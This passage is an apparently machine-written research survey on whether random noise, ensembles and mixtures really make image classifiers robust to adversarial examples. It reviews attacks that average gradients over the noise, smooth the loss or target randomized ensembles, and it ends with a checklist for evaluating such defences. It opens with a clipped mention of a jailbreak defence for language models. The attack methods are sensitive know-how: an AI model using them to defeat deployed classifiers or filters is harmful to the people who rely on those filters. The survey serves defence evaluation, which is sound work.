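Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) repairs the prompt after disrupting it so that the model can still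 answer harmless requests well.

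## Whether the gains survive an attacker who averages over the noise

Sceptics think most attacks on noisy networks have been poor. A noisy network's average output over all noise draws is a deterministic function of the image, and it can have adversarial examples like any other function. If noise only makes them harder to find by disturbing the attacker's gradient, the gain in robustness should shrink once the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

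### The 2018 attacks

Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that were said to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking. The team's attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, while keeping perturbations within the size limits in the original papers.

One of the six defences resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. The paper that proposed it reported 32.8% accuracy under an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step and averaged the gradients. This reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws.

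Another defence altered images by methods such as cropping them at random or rebuilding them from patches of clean images. It had scored over 60%, and the new attack reduced this to 0%. Some of these operations have no usable derivative, so the attackers ran them normally in the forward pass and treated them as if they did nothing in the backward pass, which gave a rough but adequate gradient.

The original test of stochastic activation pruning used only one gradient step. When attackers took many steps and averaged ten draws at each, accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The attackers also had to fix a numerical fault, because the backward pass divided by numbers close to zero.

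Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at the same limit, so these attacks did not simply break everything.

Averaging may not have been what made the difference, however. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran the attacks with one draw per step, changing only settings such as the number and size of the steps:

| Defence | Gradients per image, averaged attack | Success | Gradients per image, one draw per step | Success |
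|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Image transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

These defences had so little randomness that the resulting errors cancelled out over many small steps. A well-tuned ordinary attack was therefore enough to break them, which makes the original evaluations look even worse.

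Averaging did help the attacker against heavier noise. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that added Gaussian noise of 0.5 to its inputs, trying to force a chosen wrong class. With 1,000 gradients per image, an attack that averaged ten draws at each of 100 steps succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for an attack that took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

### Random self-ensembling under averaged gradients

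The 2018 study did not cover random self-ensembling, which uses much more noise and also adds it during training. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested this defence in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, along with simpler defences that add noise only at test time.

The simpler defences seem to work well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. PGD and C&W examples made for an undefended network reduced its accuracy to 0%. Adding noise to those images restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The type of noise hardly mattered, and deterministic compression worked about as well if it distorted the image by the same amount.

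This works because the attacks were tuned to make the smallest change that succeeds. The resulting images lie just across the class boundary, so random noise often moves them back. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the largest curvature at these images was about ten times that at the originals, which made the network's predictions less stable on the attacked images.

An attacker can remove this advantage by going a little further past the boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan built adversarial examples that withstood Laplace noise and tried them on networks that used other kinds. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 23.8% with Gaussian noise and from 91.6% to 39.2% with uniform noise, so the attacker did not need to know which kind the defender had chosen. With more computation they reduced accuracy to zero, although the C&W attack does not limit the size of the perturbation and would eventually defeat any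 network.

Adding noise to the weights was no better when the network had not been trained with it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 added no robustness, and 0.02 reduced accuracy to chance.

Random self-ensembling held up better. On a ResNet-20 with 88% clean accuracy, 40-step PGD lowered accuracy by about 10 points more when the gradient was averaged over ten noise draws than ordinary PGD did. Further draws lowered accuracy by progressively less. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that the method partly hides its gradients, but that averaging doesn't recover gradients good enough to defeat it.

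Random self-ensembling was compared with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using attacks that accounted for the noise. Adversarial training did better against PGD, and random self-ensembling did better against C&W. A network that used both was more robust than one that used either alone.

The split probably arises because adversarial training used PGD examples, while C&W produces images that barely cross the decision boundary, which are the easiest for noise to return to the correct class. Random self-ensembling's advantage was also modest. At $c = 0.4$, the attack needed an average Euclidean distortion of 0.63 against random self-ensembling and 0.57 against adversarial training.

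Some of the accuracy that remains after averaging may reflect real robustness, since training with noise can flatten the loss around an image. But if extra noise draws help the attack less and less, that only means the number of draws is no longer its main obstacle. The attack may still take too few steps, or steps of the wrong size. The averaged loss could also be so bumpy that even its exact gradient doesn't reliably point to higher loss a short distance away.

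### When averaging over draws is not enough

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, tested the last possibility. Their attack averages over noise draws and also over points near the current image:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(x+\eta_i,\,\xi_{ij}), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$$

The attacker chooses the $\eta_i$, which spread $m$ points around the image. The $\xi_{ij}$ are the defender's noise draws, $n$ for each point. Averaging over the points smooths out small bumps in the loss and leaves the broader slope. A spread of $s = 0.05$ worked best. A smaller spread puts the points too close together to smooth the loss, and a larger one puts them too far from the image to be informative.

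They attacked four noisy networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD:

| Defence | One gradient per step | 16 draws | 16 nearby points | 16 points with 16 draws each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-SNN | 46.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| Parametric noise injection | 50.6% | 49.1% | 48.7% | 34.8% |
| Learn2Perturb | 58.9% | 54.4% | 55.0% | 47.2% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 72.0% | 58.4% | 61.1% | 53.3% |

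Parametric noise injection would have passed the usual check, since averaging over 16 noise draws lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points, but the combined attack lowered it by almost 16 points.

Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of averaging solve different problems and that an attacker needs both. The table doesn't quite establish this, because the combined attack uses 256 gradients per step while each of the others uses 16. Every nearby point also gets a fresh noise draw, so the gain may come largely from having 256 draws. They also tried up to 32 draws without nearby points, which was less effective than the combined attack, but an equal comparison would need 256. Better evidence for smoothing comes from a defence with no randomness, which replaces the usual activation function with a discontinuous one. Smoothing reduced its accuracy from 58.0% to 33.1%.

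More attack steps lowered accuracy further. With 100 steps, parametric noise injection scored 31.4% before smoothing and 13.7% after it. Rakin and colleagues had reported that its accuracy levelled off after about 40 steps and stayed above that of plain adversarial training. Eustratiadis and colleagues' own earlier defence, weight-covariance alignment, fell from 58.6% to 37.6%. The comparison doesn't include a plain adversarially trained network, so it doesn't show how much the same attack would have lowered the accuracy of the standard baseline.

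### Training against the averaged attack

*Adv-BNN*, the Bayesian successor to random self-ensembling, had already been tested against an attack that drew new weights at every step. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) attacked the released STL-10 model with gradients averaged over several draws of the weights per step. Both attacks ran for 150 steps, after which more steps made no difference, and the network averaged 40 draws for each prediction.

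| Network | Clean | Limit 0.035, one draw | Limit 0.035, averaged | Limit 0.07, one draw | Limit 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| *Adv-BNN* | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| *Adv-BNN* retrained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

(The adversarially trained network has no noise, so an averaged attack would be identical to the ordinary one.)

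*Adv-BNN* originally led adversarial training by 7 points at the smaller limit and 10 at the larger one. When the attacker averaged gradients over the noise, it was level with adversarial training at the smaller limit and slightly behind at the larger one. Part of the original lead also came from a weak baseline, which Zimmermann improved by adjusting its training settings.

Retraining on the averaged attack put *Adv-BNN* ahead by 0.6 and 2.6 points. Zimmermann thinks a difference this small could come from the choice of settings. Retraining also lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points. The original *Adv-BNN* may have been the better trade-off at the smaller limit, where it matched the robustness of adversarial training with 6 points more clean accuracy.

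At the larger limit, retraining widened the gap between the two attacks from 12.5 points to 17.8. The retrained network was therefore even harder to attack with single draws, so testing with those alone would have overestimated its robustness by more.

Zimmermann doesn't say how many draws the attack averaged, and faults in the published code prevented tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143. One dataset is enough to show that the original attack was inadequate, but it gives little indication of how large the overestimate was on other datasets.

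### Why learning to tolerate the noise can remove the protection

Noise usually ruins clean accuracy unless the network trains with it. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes much of the protection. Let $t_\theta$ be a random change to the input and $F$ the classifier. A classifier that tolerates the change perfectly satisfies

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)$$

for every image and every draw of $\theta$. An attacker can then ignore the defence, because an adversarial example for $F$ works under every draw.

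They show how the protection disappears in a small example. Inputs are single numbers, with a mean of 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign. The defender adds noise with a mean of 1, because real transformations tend to shift the data as well as spread it out. Retraining moves the decision boundary to correct for the shift, and a vote over many draws then cancels the remaining randomness. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move an input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

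| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct predictions that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, with a vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where noise appears to help until retraining and voting remove the benefit. By ordinary robust accuracy, the noise never helped. It made the classifier wrong more often even without an attack, and the measure in the last column excludes the fragile predictions lost this way.

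The same pattern appeared on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One defence applied up to six random transformations to each image. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, it was almost impossible for the attack to force a chosen wrong class before fine-tuning and much easier afterwards, though the noise kept more of its defensive effect than the transformations did.

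Gaussian noise is an awkward case for this argument because tolerating it can produce robustness instead of removing it. If a network gives the same answer under almost all draws of the noise, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that its vote is robust within some distance.

The two results are compatible because they concern attacks of very different sizes. Gao and colleagues allowed a change of 8/255 to every colour value, which has a Euclidean length of up to about 12 on a 224-by-224 image. With noise of 0.5 and 100,000 draws, a certificate can cover changes of length 1.9 at most. A network that learns to tolerate noise can therefore resist small changes and still be vulnerable to the larger ones that most papers test. In the one-dimensional example, the vote reproduces the original classifier, but in a real network it can produce a smoother one.

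Gao and colleagues accept randomized smoothing as a way to certify robustness. In a companion post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), they also suggest using randomness to choose between independent ways of solving a task, such as classifying a sound from different frequency bands. An attacker would then have to fool all of them with one change, and the defender would not have to train the network to ignore the defence.

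### The defenders' replies

Some defenders object that attackers declare success too early. *Stochastic Security* (2020) describes a defence that moves each image through a long random process before classifying it, and averages the results over repeated draws. It argues that the real classifier is the average over all draws, so a wrong answer on one draw does not defeat it. On this view, attackers should use enough draws to approximate that average before they count an attack as successful. Attackers and defenders had typically used about 10 to 30 draws, or only one.

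This is a fair requirement, and the 2018 attacks largely met it. If the network gets an image wrong on ten draws out of ten, it very likely gets that image wrong most of the time. With a true error rate below 74%, ten errors in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The requirement also applies to the defender, who can't claim the robustness of the average while deploying a single draw.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, added uniform noise of up to 8/255 to the inputs of adversarially trained networks at test time. They report that the gradient averaging built into AutoAttack didn't reduce accuracy.

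The gain was very small to begin with, however. For a network trained with TRADES, noise raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1% to 54.5%. When Wu and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all nine of their attacks, accuracy was 53.06% without noise and 53.02% with it. The large gains were against attacks that stop close to the decision boundary, such as Square, where noise raised accuracy from 59.5% to 67.8%.

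The noise was also small, with a standard deviation of about 0.018, less than a tenth of the input noise in random self-ensembling. Wu and colleagues don't state the number of draws where they report this test, but with noise this weak, gradients from different draws probably agreed closely, so averaging more of them would probably have changed little. The result therefore can't be used to defend methods with heavier noise. Wu and colleagues preferred a perturbation computed separately for each image, because random noise did so little against PGD.

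Other defenders did average their gradients. Wang and colleagues used five draws for the noisy residual ensembles, but a later test with 20 draws and more varied attacks showed that five was too few. Jeddi and colleagues used 80 for Learn2Perturb and still reported 53% accuracy. The number of draws was reasonable, but the attack probably took too few steps. Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained the same defence and got 56.1% under ten steps of PGD, almost the same as the original result with seven steps. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to 20.5% before they added any smoothing.

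### Recent test-time defences

In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a defence that needs no retraining. They shift the image by a few pixels, compute its features, shift the features back into place, and average over many such shifts. They claim to recover up to 68.1% of the accuracy that image classifiers lose to attacks, measured by top-five accuracy on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 2/255.

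The tested version uses every whole-pixel shift up to a chosen distance (49 shifts for a distance of three pixels), so it isn't random despite its name. An attacker can therefore calculate the exact gradient of the average without sampling.

These are the CIFAR-10 results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18:

| Network and attacker | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
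| No shifts | 85.0% | 48.2% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| Shifts | 84.9% | 56.1% | 55.2% | 55.5% | 49.8% |
| Shifts, attacker uses every shifted pass | 84.9% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 52.7% | – |

About two thirds of the gain survived 100 steps of PGD by an attacker who used the gradients from every shift. That is a better result than for most noise defences, and the defence hardly affected clean accuracy. But the third row has no AutoAttack result, and AutoAttack was the most damaging attack in the other two rows. The ImageNet comparison does not include an informed attacker.

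The theory is also weak here. Lao and colleagues show that averaging $N$ shifts reduces an attack's effect by a factor of about $\sqrt N$ if its effects under different shifts are uncorrelated, but an informed attacker looks for a change whose effects agree across shifts. Lao and colleagues also point out that attacking all the shifts took eight times as long, but Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument because slowing an attack doesn't make a network more robust.

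Stalder and colleagues (2026) combine noise with bilateral filters, which smooth an image by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. They claim that the combination is "supralinear", meaning that it adds more robustness than the noise and the filter do separately. Testing this claim requires a particularly careful attack. If an attack works against the noise alone and the filter alone but fails against both together, the measured gain will be supralinear even if the true gain isn't. The attacker must average over the noise and differentiate through the filter, and should check that each part of the attack still works with the other in place. Gao and colleagues' argument about tolerance also applies, because the network trains with its noise.

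### What a sound test must contain

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes randomized defences as notoriously difficult to evaluate, and concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled reason for using it. Taken together, the failures above suggest the following procedure:

1. Put the complete defence inside the attack, including its noise, its filters and the way it combines predictions. If some part has no useful derivative, replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass only.
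2. Tune an ordinary attack first. Try several step sizes and add steps until accuracy stops falling, which may take hundreds or thousands.
3. Increase the number of draws per step in the same way, and report accuracy at each number. Then repeat the search over steps, because the best settings change with the number of draws.
4. Average over nearby points as well, and compare this with an attack that spends the same number of gradients on extra draws alone.
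5. Run attacks that don't use the target's gradients, such as transfer and query attacks. If they do more damage, the gradient attack has failed.
6. Classify the final images again with fresh noise, using the same number of draws as the deployed system.

The last step keeps chance errors from counting against the defender. Suppose a network misclassifies an attacked image on 5% of draws. If a tester runs ten attacks and counts any single error as a success, the tester will record a failure on that image about 40% of the time. Taking the worst result for each image is the right rule for a deterministic network, but each apparent success against a noisy network needs a retest.

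If the attack works, accuracy should also fall steadily as the limit on perturbation size grows. If 100,000 random points within the limit include an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD isn't working.

Running such a test for 100 steps, with 16 points per step and 16 draws per point, takes 25,600 gradients per image, or about 26 million for a thousand images. Some defences may need more. For the trained modules of Ye and colleagues, one accurate gradient could take thousands of draws. When averaging takes that much computation, a high score under averaged gradients is weak evidence of robustness, and attacks that avoid gradients matter more.

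## Whether the benefit comes from the randomness or from the averaging

Noise at test time keeps the attacker from knowing exactly which network will classify the image, and it lets the defender combine many slightly different predictions. A defender can separate these effects. Reusing a fixed set of noise patterns for every image keeps the averaging but removes the unpredictability, and using a single fresh draw for each prediction does the reverse.

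### Two classifiers and a coin

Take an image that two classifiers both get right. A classifier's margin is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, so a negative margin means a mistake. Suppose only two changes to the image do any damage, and the attacker must choose one before the defender picks a classifier:

| Case | Change | Margin of classifier 1 | Margin of classifier 2 | Average margin |
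|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mistakes | A | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Narrow mistakes | B | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Wide mistakes | A | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Wide mistakes | B | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

A defender who always uses the same classifier scores 0 in both cases, because the attacker picks the change that fools it. Tossing a coin to choose the classifier scores 1/2 in both cases, since either change fools only one of them. Averaging the margins scores 1 when the mistakes are narrow and 0 when they are wide. Adding up probabilities, as random self-ensembling does, gives the same results here, because with two classes the true class gets an average probability of 0.59 when the mistakes are narrow and 0.41 when they are wide.

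When a coin toss decides which of two classifiers to use, accuracy under attack depends only on how many of them the attacker can fool with the same change. When their outputs are averaged, accuracy also depends on how confident each classifier is, because one confident mistake can outweigh a correct but less confident answer. Neither method helps if a single change fools both classifiers.

### Votes over many draws

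A noisy network provides many classifiers, one for each draw of the noise, and a majority vote among them favours whichever answer is already more likely on a single draw. Let $p$ be the probability that one fresh draw classifies a particular attacked image correctly. If $p$ is 60%, a majority vote of 11 draws is correct about 75% of the time, and a vote of 51 draws about 93%. If $p$ is 40%, the same votes are correct only about 25% and 7% of the time.

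This is probably why averaging helped random self-ensembling under weak attacks, which leave $p$ above one half on most images, but not under strong ones. If an attack lowers $p$ from 100% to 60% on an image, a single draw is wrong 40% of the time, but a long vote is still almost always right. If the attack lowers $p$ a little further, to 40%, the long vote is almost always wrong, while a single draw is still right 40% of the time.

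The effect of voting on overall accuracy depends on how $p$ varies between images. If 60% of images have a $p$ of 100% and the rest have a $p$ of zero, voting doesn't change the accuracy.

### How many draws each side takes

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, varied the number of draws for the attacker and the defender separately. More draws for the attacker lowered accuracy in every network they tested, including under PGD with 100 steps. More draws for the defender raised clean accuracy but did little under attack. These are some of their results when the attacker averaged over 100 draws, mostly in a single step, with a Euclidean limit of 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10:

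| Network | Clean, 1 draw | Clean, 100 draws | Attacked, 1 draw | Attacked, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random weights, Bayesian training | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random weights, maximum likelihood | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, input noise with variance 0.1 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout rate 0.6 | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

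Däubener and Fischer's conclusion that the defender's number of draws doesn't affect robustness is a little too strong, since the second network gained 3.3 points, well beyond the variation between repeated tests. Voting would produce the flat results elsewhere if about as many attacked images had a $p$ slightly above one half as slightly below. The balance could shift at another attack strength, as it did for random self-ensembling.

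Their explanation is geometric. For a classifier with linear scores, the prediction survives the attacker's change $\delta$ when

$$\frac{m}{\|g\|\cos\alpha} > \|\delta\|$$

where $m$ is the margin under the defender's draws, $g$ is the gradient that would reduce it fastest, and $\alpha$ is the angle between $g$ and $\delta$. (If the angle is 90° or more, the attack can't succeed at any length.) More draws for the attacker bring $\delta$ closer to the mean gradient, which reduces the angle.

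Suppose the mean gradient has a length of 1, single gradients have a total variance of 3 around it, and the average margin is 0.4. In a space with many dimensions, an attacker who uses one draw makes only about half the possible progress with each step, and typically has to move the image by 0.8. The distance falls to about 0.46 with ten draws and about 0.41 with 100, close to the minimum of 0.4.

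More draws for the defender also reduce the angle, but they shorten $g$ by averaging out its random part. The two effects cancel in the expected value of $\|g\|\cos\alpha$, so the defender's number of draws has little influence on it.

The paper also argues that the attacker can never fully overcome the defence, because some angle remains even after infinitely many attack draws. The same calculation casts doubt on this, because with unlimited attack draws the expected value of $\|g\|\cos\alpha$ equals the length of the mean gradient, as it would for a deterministic classifier that averages over all the noise. The remaining angle therefore provides no protection on average. It makes individual predictions less certain, which helps the defender only on images that the averaged classifier would misclassify.

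### Replacing random noise with fixed noise

The most direct way to test whether a defence needs randomness is to remove it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues did this for three defences on CIFAR-10 in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They reset the random seed before every prediction, so that each image received the same noise, and ran PGD against the random and fixed versions using each defence's published code.

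For randomized smoothing, the two versions had nearly the same accuracy under attack once the vote included about five noisy copies, far fewer than the usual 100. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining predictions for inputs near the image. An attacker who knows the noise patterns could in principle tailor an attack to them, but PGD gained almost nothing from this when there were five or more patterns.

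The second defence uses an energy-based model, a classifier that also estimates how plausible an image is. The defence adds noise to the image, then adjusts the result step by step to make it more plausible. The random and fixed versions behaved almost identically at four attack sizes, whether the defence processed one, two or five copies of each image.

The third defence, diffusion purification, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model before classifying the image. Here, randomness made a difference:

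| Noise patterns | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One, used every time | 67% |
| Two, in alternation | 83% |
| Fresh random noise | 88% |

Three alternating patterns did as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version keeps 76% of the random version's accuracy, so most of the robustness comes from the denoising. But a loss of 21 points is too large to dismiss. Changing the noise may protect some images, as in the coin toss, or it may only disturb the attacker's gradients. With only two patterns, an attacker could average the gradients of both exactly, and testing this attack would help to distinguish the two explanations.

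Fixed noise also has a cost, because the smoothing certificate no longer applies. Its statistical guarantee requires noise draws that the attacker can't anticipate. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove that enough fixed draws can still preserve robustness. Suppose that for some image, every allowed attack leaves a random classifier with an error rate below $\tfrac12-\eta$. A majority vote over

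$$t = \frac{100}{\eta^2}\log\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\beta}$$

draws, chosen once and then kept, will classify nearly all such images correctly under every allowed attack. Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible attacked versions of an image, and $\beta$ is a small allowance for failure.

The theorem shows that randomness isn't necessary in principle, but it requires a very large number of draws. If an attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight whole brightness levels, there are $17^{3072}$ possible versions of the image. With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives about 87 million draws.

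In practice, far fewer seem to be enough. Ahmadi and colleagues tested a defence that replaces three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer with random ones. They trained 11 ResNet-18s, each with its own fixed random filters, and took a majority vote. The vote scored 63.0% under 20-step PGD and 67.0% under AutoAttack. One network with fresh filters for each of 30 draws scored 62.5% under PGD and 65.9% under AutoAttack.

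This isn't a clean test of fixed against fresh noise, because the fixed version also had 11 separately trained sets of weights. AutoAttack was less damaging than PGD against both versions, which again suggests that the attacks were weak. Still, removing the randomness evidently didn't weaken the defence against these attacks.

### An attacker who keeps trying

Randomness has a disadvantage that ordinary robust accuracy doesn't measure. An attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly and need only one success. If a random classifier gets the image right with probability $p$ each time, it gets all $N$ independent attempts right with probability $p^N$. At $p = 99\%$, this falls to 37% after a hundred attempts. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

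Voting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a $p$ of 60% and a fresh vote of 11 draws each time, each answer is right about 75% of the time, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row is about 6%. If the defender had fixed the 11 noise patterns in advance, the chance of being right on all ten attempts would be 75%. Lucas and colleagues found the same pattern for randomized smoothing, where the random version did worse than the fixed one even with votes of 100 draws.

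(They describe $p^N$ as guaranteed to be no higher than the fixed classifier's accuracy. That is true on average over the choice of fixed noise, but an unlucky choice can leave the fixed classifier wrong on an image that the random one usually gets right.)

How much this matters depends on the application. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter can upload it many times, while someone trying to fool a camera at a particular moment may have only one chance. Most theoretical work on randomized classifiers measures the average error on a single attempt, so its conclusions don't carry over to attackers who can keep trying.

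Lucas and colleagues also prefer deterministic defences because they are easier to check. A tester can pick a few random directions around an image, search a grid of points along them, and see whether PGD finds adversarial examples in the same small region. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and is known to mask gradients. A single run of PGD found 63% of the images that at least one of their methods had shown to be vulnerable, compared with 95% for the grid search. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and 98%. With random noise, a tester would have to test every point on the grid many times.

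### The case for mixing classifiers

The theoretical argument for randomness comes from game theory. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, treat defence as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other chooses how to alter the images. They prove that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that no classifier and attack are each the best reply to the other. This is because retraining against any attack always leaves the classifier vulnerable to a different one.

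They then show how to improve on any deterministic classifier $h_1$. Their method finds the best attack on $h_1$ and chooses $h_2$ to be the classifier that does best against that attack. It then uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise. In a small example with points on a plane, the attacker could fool the original classifier on 8 points. Moving the boundary, as adversarial training does, reduced this to 7, and an equal mixture reduced it to 6.5 on average.

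Both proofs assume that the attacker pays a price $\lambda$ for altering an image (or for the distance it moves). With a price per image, the mixture is better whenever

$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1$$

This condition makes $1-\alpha$ smaller than $\lambda$, so the attacker gains less from fooling only $h_2$ than it loses to the penalty. The permitted range for $\alpha$ disappears as $\lambda$ falls to zero, so the result doesn't cover the usual attacker, who can make any change within a size limit without penalty.

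*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) removes some of the restrictions by letting both players randomize. The best achievable score is then the same whichever player commits to a strategy first, and strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium always exist. But even if a good random strategy exists, training may not find it, and it may not beat the best deterministic one.

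### A better attack on the mixture

Pinot and colleagues built a practical defence from their theorem. They trained one network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples made for the first, then used the second for 20% of predictions. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 55% accurate under 100 steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The attack used the exact average over the two networks, so sampling error couldn't explain the gain.

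In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) rebuilt the defence and found that the improvement wasn't real. They showed that attacking the average loss can fail even when the average is exact. Suppose the attacker can move a point by a distance of 1. Classifier 1 changes its answer if the point moves 0.9 to the right, and classifier 2 changes its answer if it moves 0.9 up. Moving the point diagonally raises the average cross-entropy loss the most, but takes it only 0.71 to the right and 0.71 up, which fools neither classifier. Moving it the full distance to the right would fool classifier 1.

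The ARC attack works through the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. At each step it moves towards that network's nearest decision boundary and keeps the move unless it raises the mixture's average accuracy. For a mixture of two ResNet-20s, ARC lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of the first network alone. The mixture was also worse than plain adversarial training on the four other architectures tested, and on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

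Simple arithmetic could have shown that the 61.1% accuracy measured under the averaged attack was too high. In the rebuilt defence, the first network handled about 90% of predictions and misclassified 54.3% of images under PGD. An attacker who ignored the second network would therefore cause errors at least 49% of the time, so the mixture's accuracy couldn't be above about 51%. The same check works for any randomized ensemble and requires only one ordinary attack on each member.

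ARC needs a finite list of networks, so it doesn't apply directly to continuous noise, though a tester could use it on a sample of noise draws. It also may not be the strongest attack on mixtures. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023) sets out two properties that an attack on mixtures should have, shows that existing attacks lack at least one of them, and proposes a replacement.

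### When a coin toss helps

In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers pays off. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their error rates under attack. Let $q$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same change. Mixing beats the better classifier only if $q > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$. In that case a fair coin is best, and the error rate is

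$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-q)$$

If both classifiers are wrong on half of the attacked images and $q$ is 10%, the coin toss lowers the error from 50% to 45%. If one has an error rate of 50% and the other 65%, a $q$ of 10% is too small for the coin toss to help, and the defender should use only the better one. The formula also explains why the earlier mixture failed, since its second network had almost no robustness of its own.

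*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) extends this to any number of classifiers, including the infinite family that noise produces. The error of a mixture equals the average error of its members minus the "matching penny gap". At each image, this gap is the share of members that the attacker can fool using a separate change for each, minus the largest share that a single change can fool. The gap is never negative, so a mixture's error is never higher than the average error of its members.

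Averaging two classifiers' margins can give lower accuracy under attack than choosing one of the classifiers at random. Suppose an attacker can make classifier 1 badly wrong on half of the images and classifier 2 badly wrong on the other half, while the other classifier is narrowly right each time. Each classifier scores 50%, and so does a random choice between them, on average. Averaging their margins scores zero, because on every image the large wrong margin outweighs the small correct one.

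Real mixtures gain much less than theory allows because adversarial examples transfer well between networks. Five equally robust networks could in principle cut the error to a fifth. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five ResNet-20s specifically for random selection, and accuracy under ARC rose from 42.0% to 47.4%. Five networks trained separately, with no attempt to make them different, reached 45.8%.

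Four ResNet-18s scored 52.13% under attack when the defender picked one at random. A different set of four, trained to work together, scored 52.15% when the defender averaged their outputs. Averaging was more accurate on clean images, at 85.1% against 83.5%, but took four times as much computation. In this experiment, the advantage of randomness was that a robust ensemble took less computation to run.

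### Whether a deterministic classifier can do as well

For problems with two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any random classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers "class 1". The deterministic classifier answers "class 1" whenever $h(x)$ is above a chosen threshold between 0 and 1.

Consider an image of class 1 on which the attacker can lower $h$ to 0.7 but no further. The random classifier is wrong 30% of the time. The deterministic one is wrong only if its threshold is 0.7 or higher, which is true of 30% of the possible thresholds. The same reasoning works for the other class. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers have the same error as the random one, so at least one of them must do at least as well.

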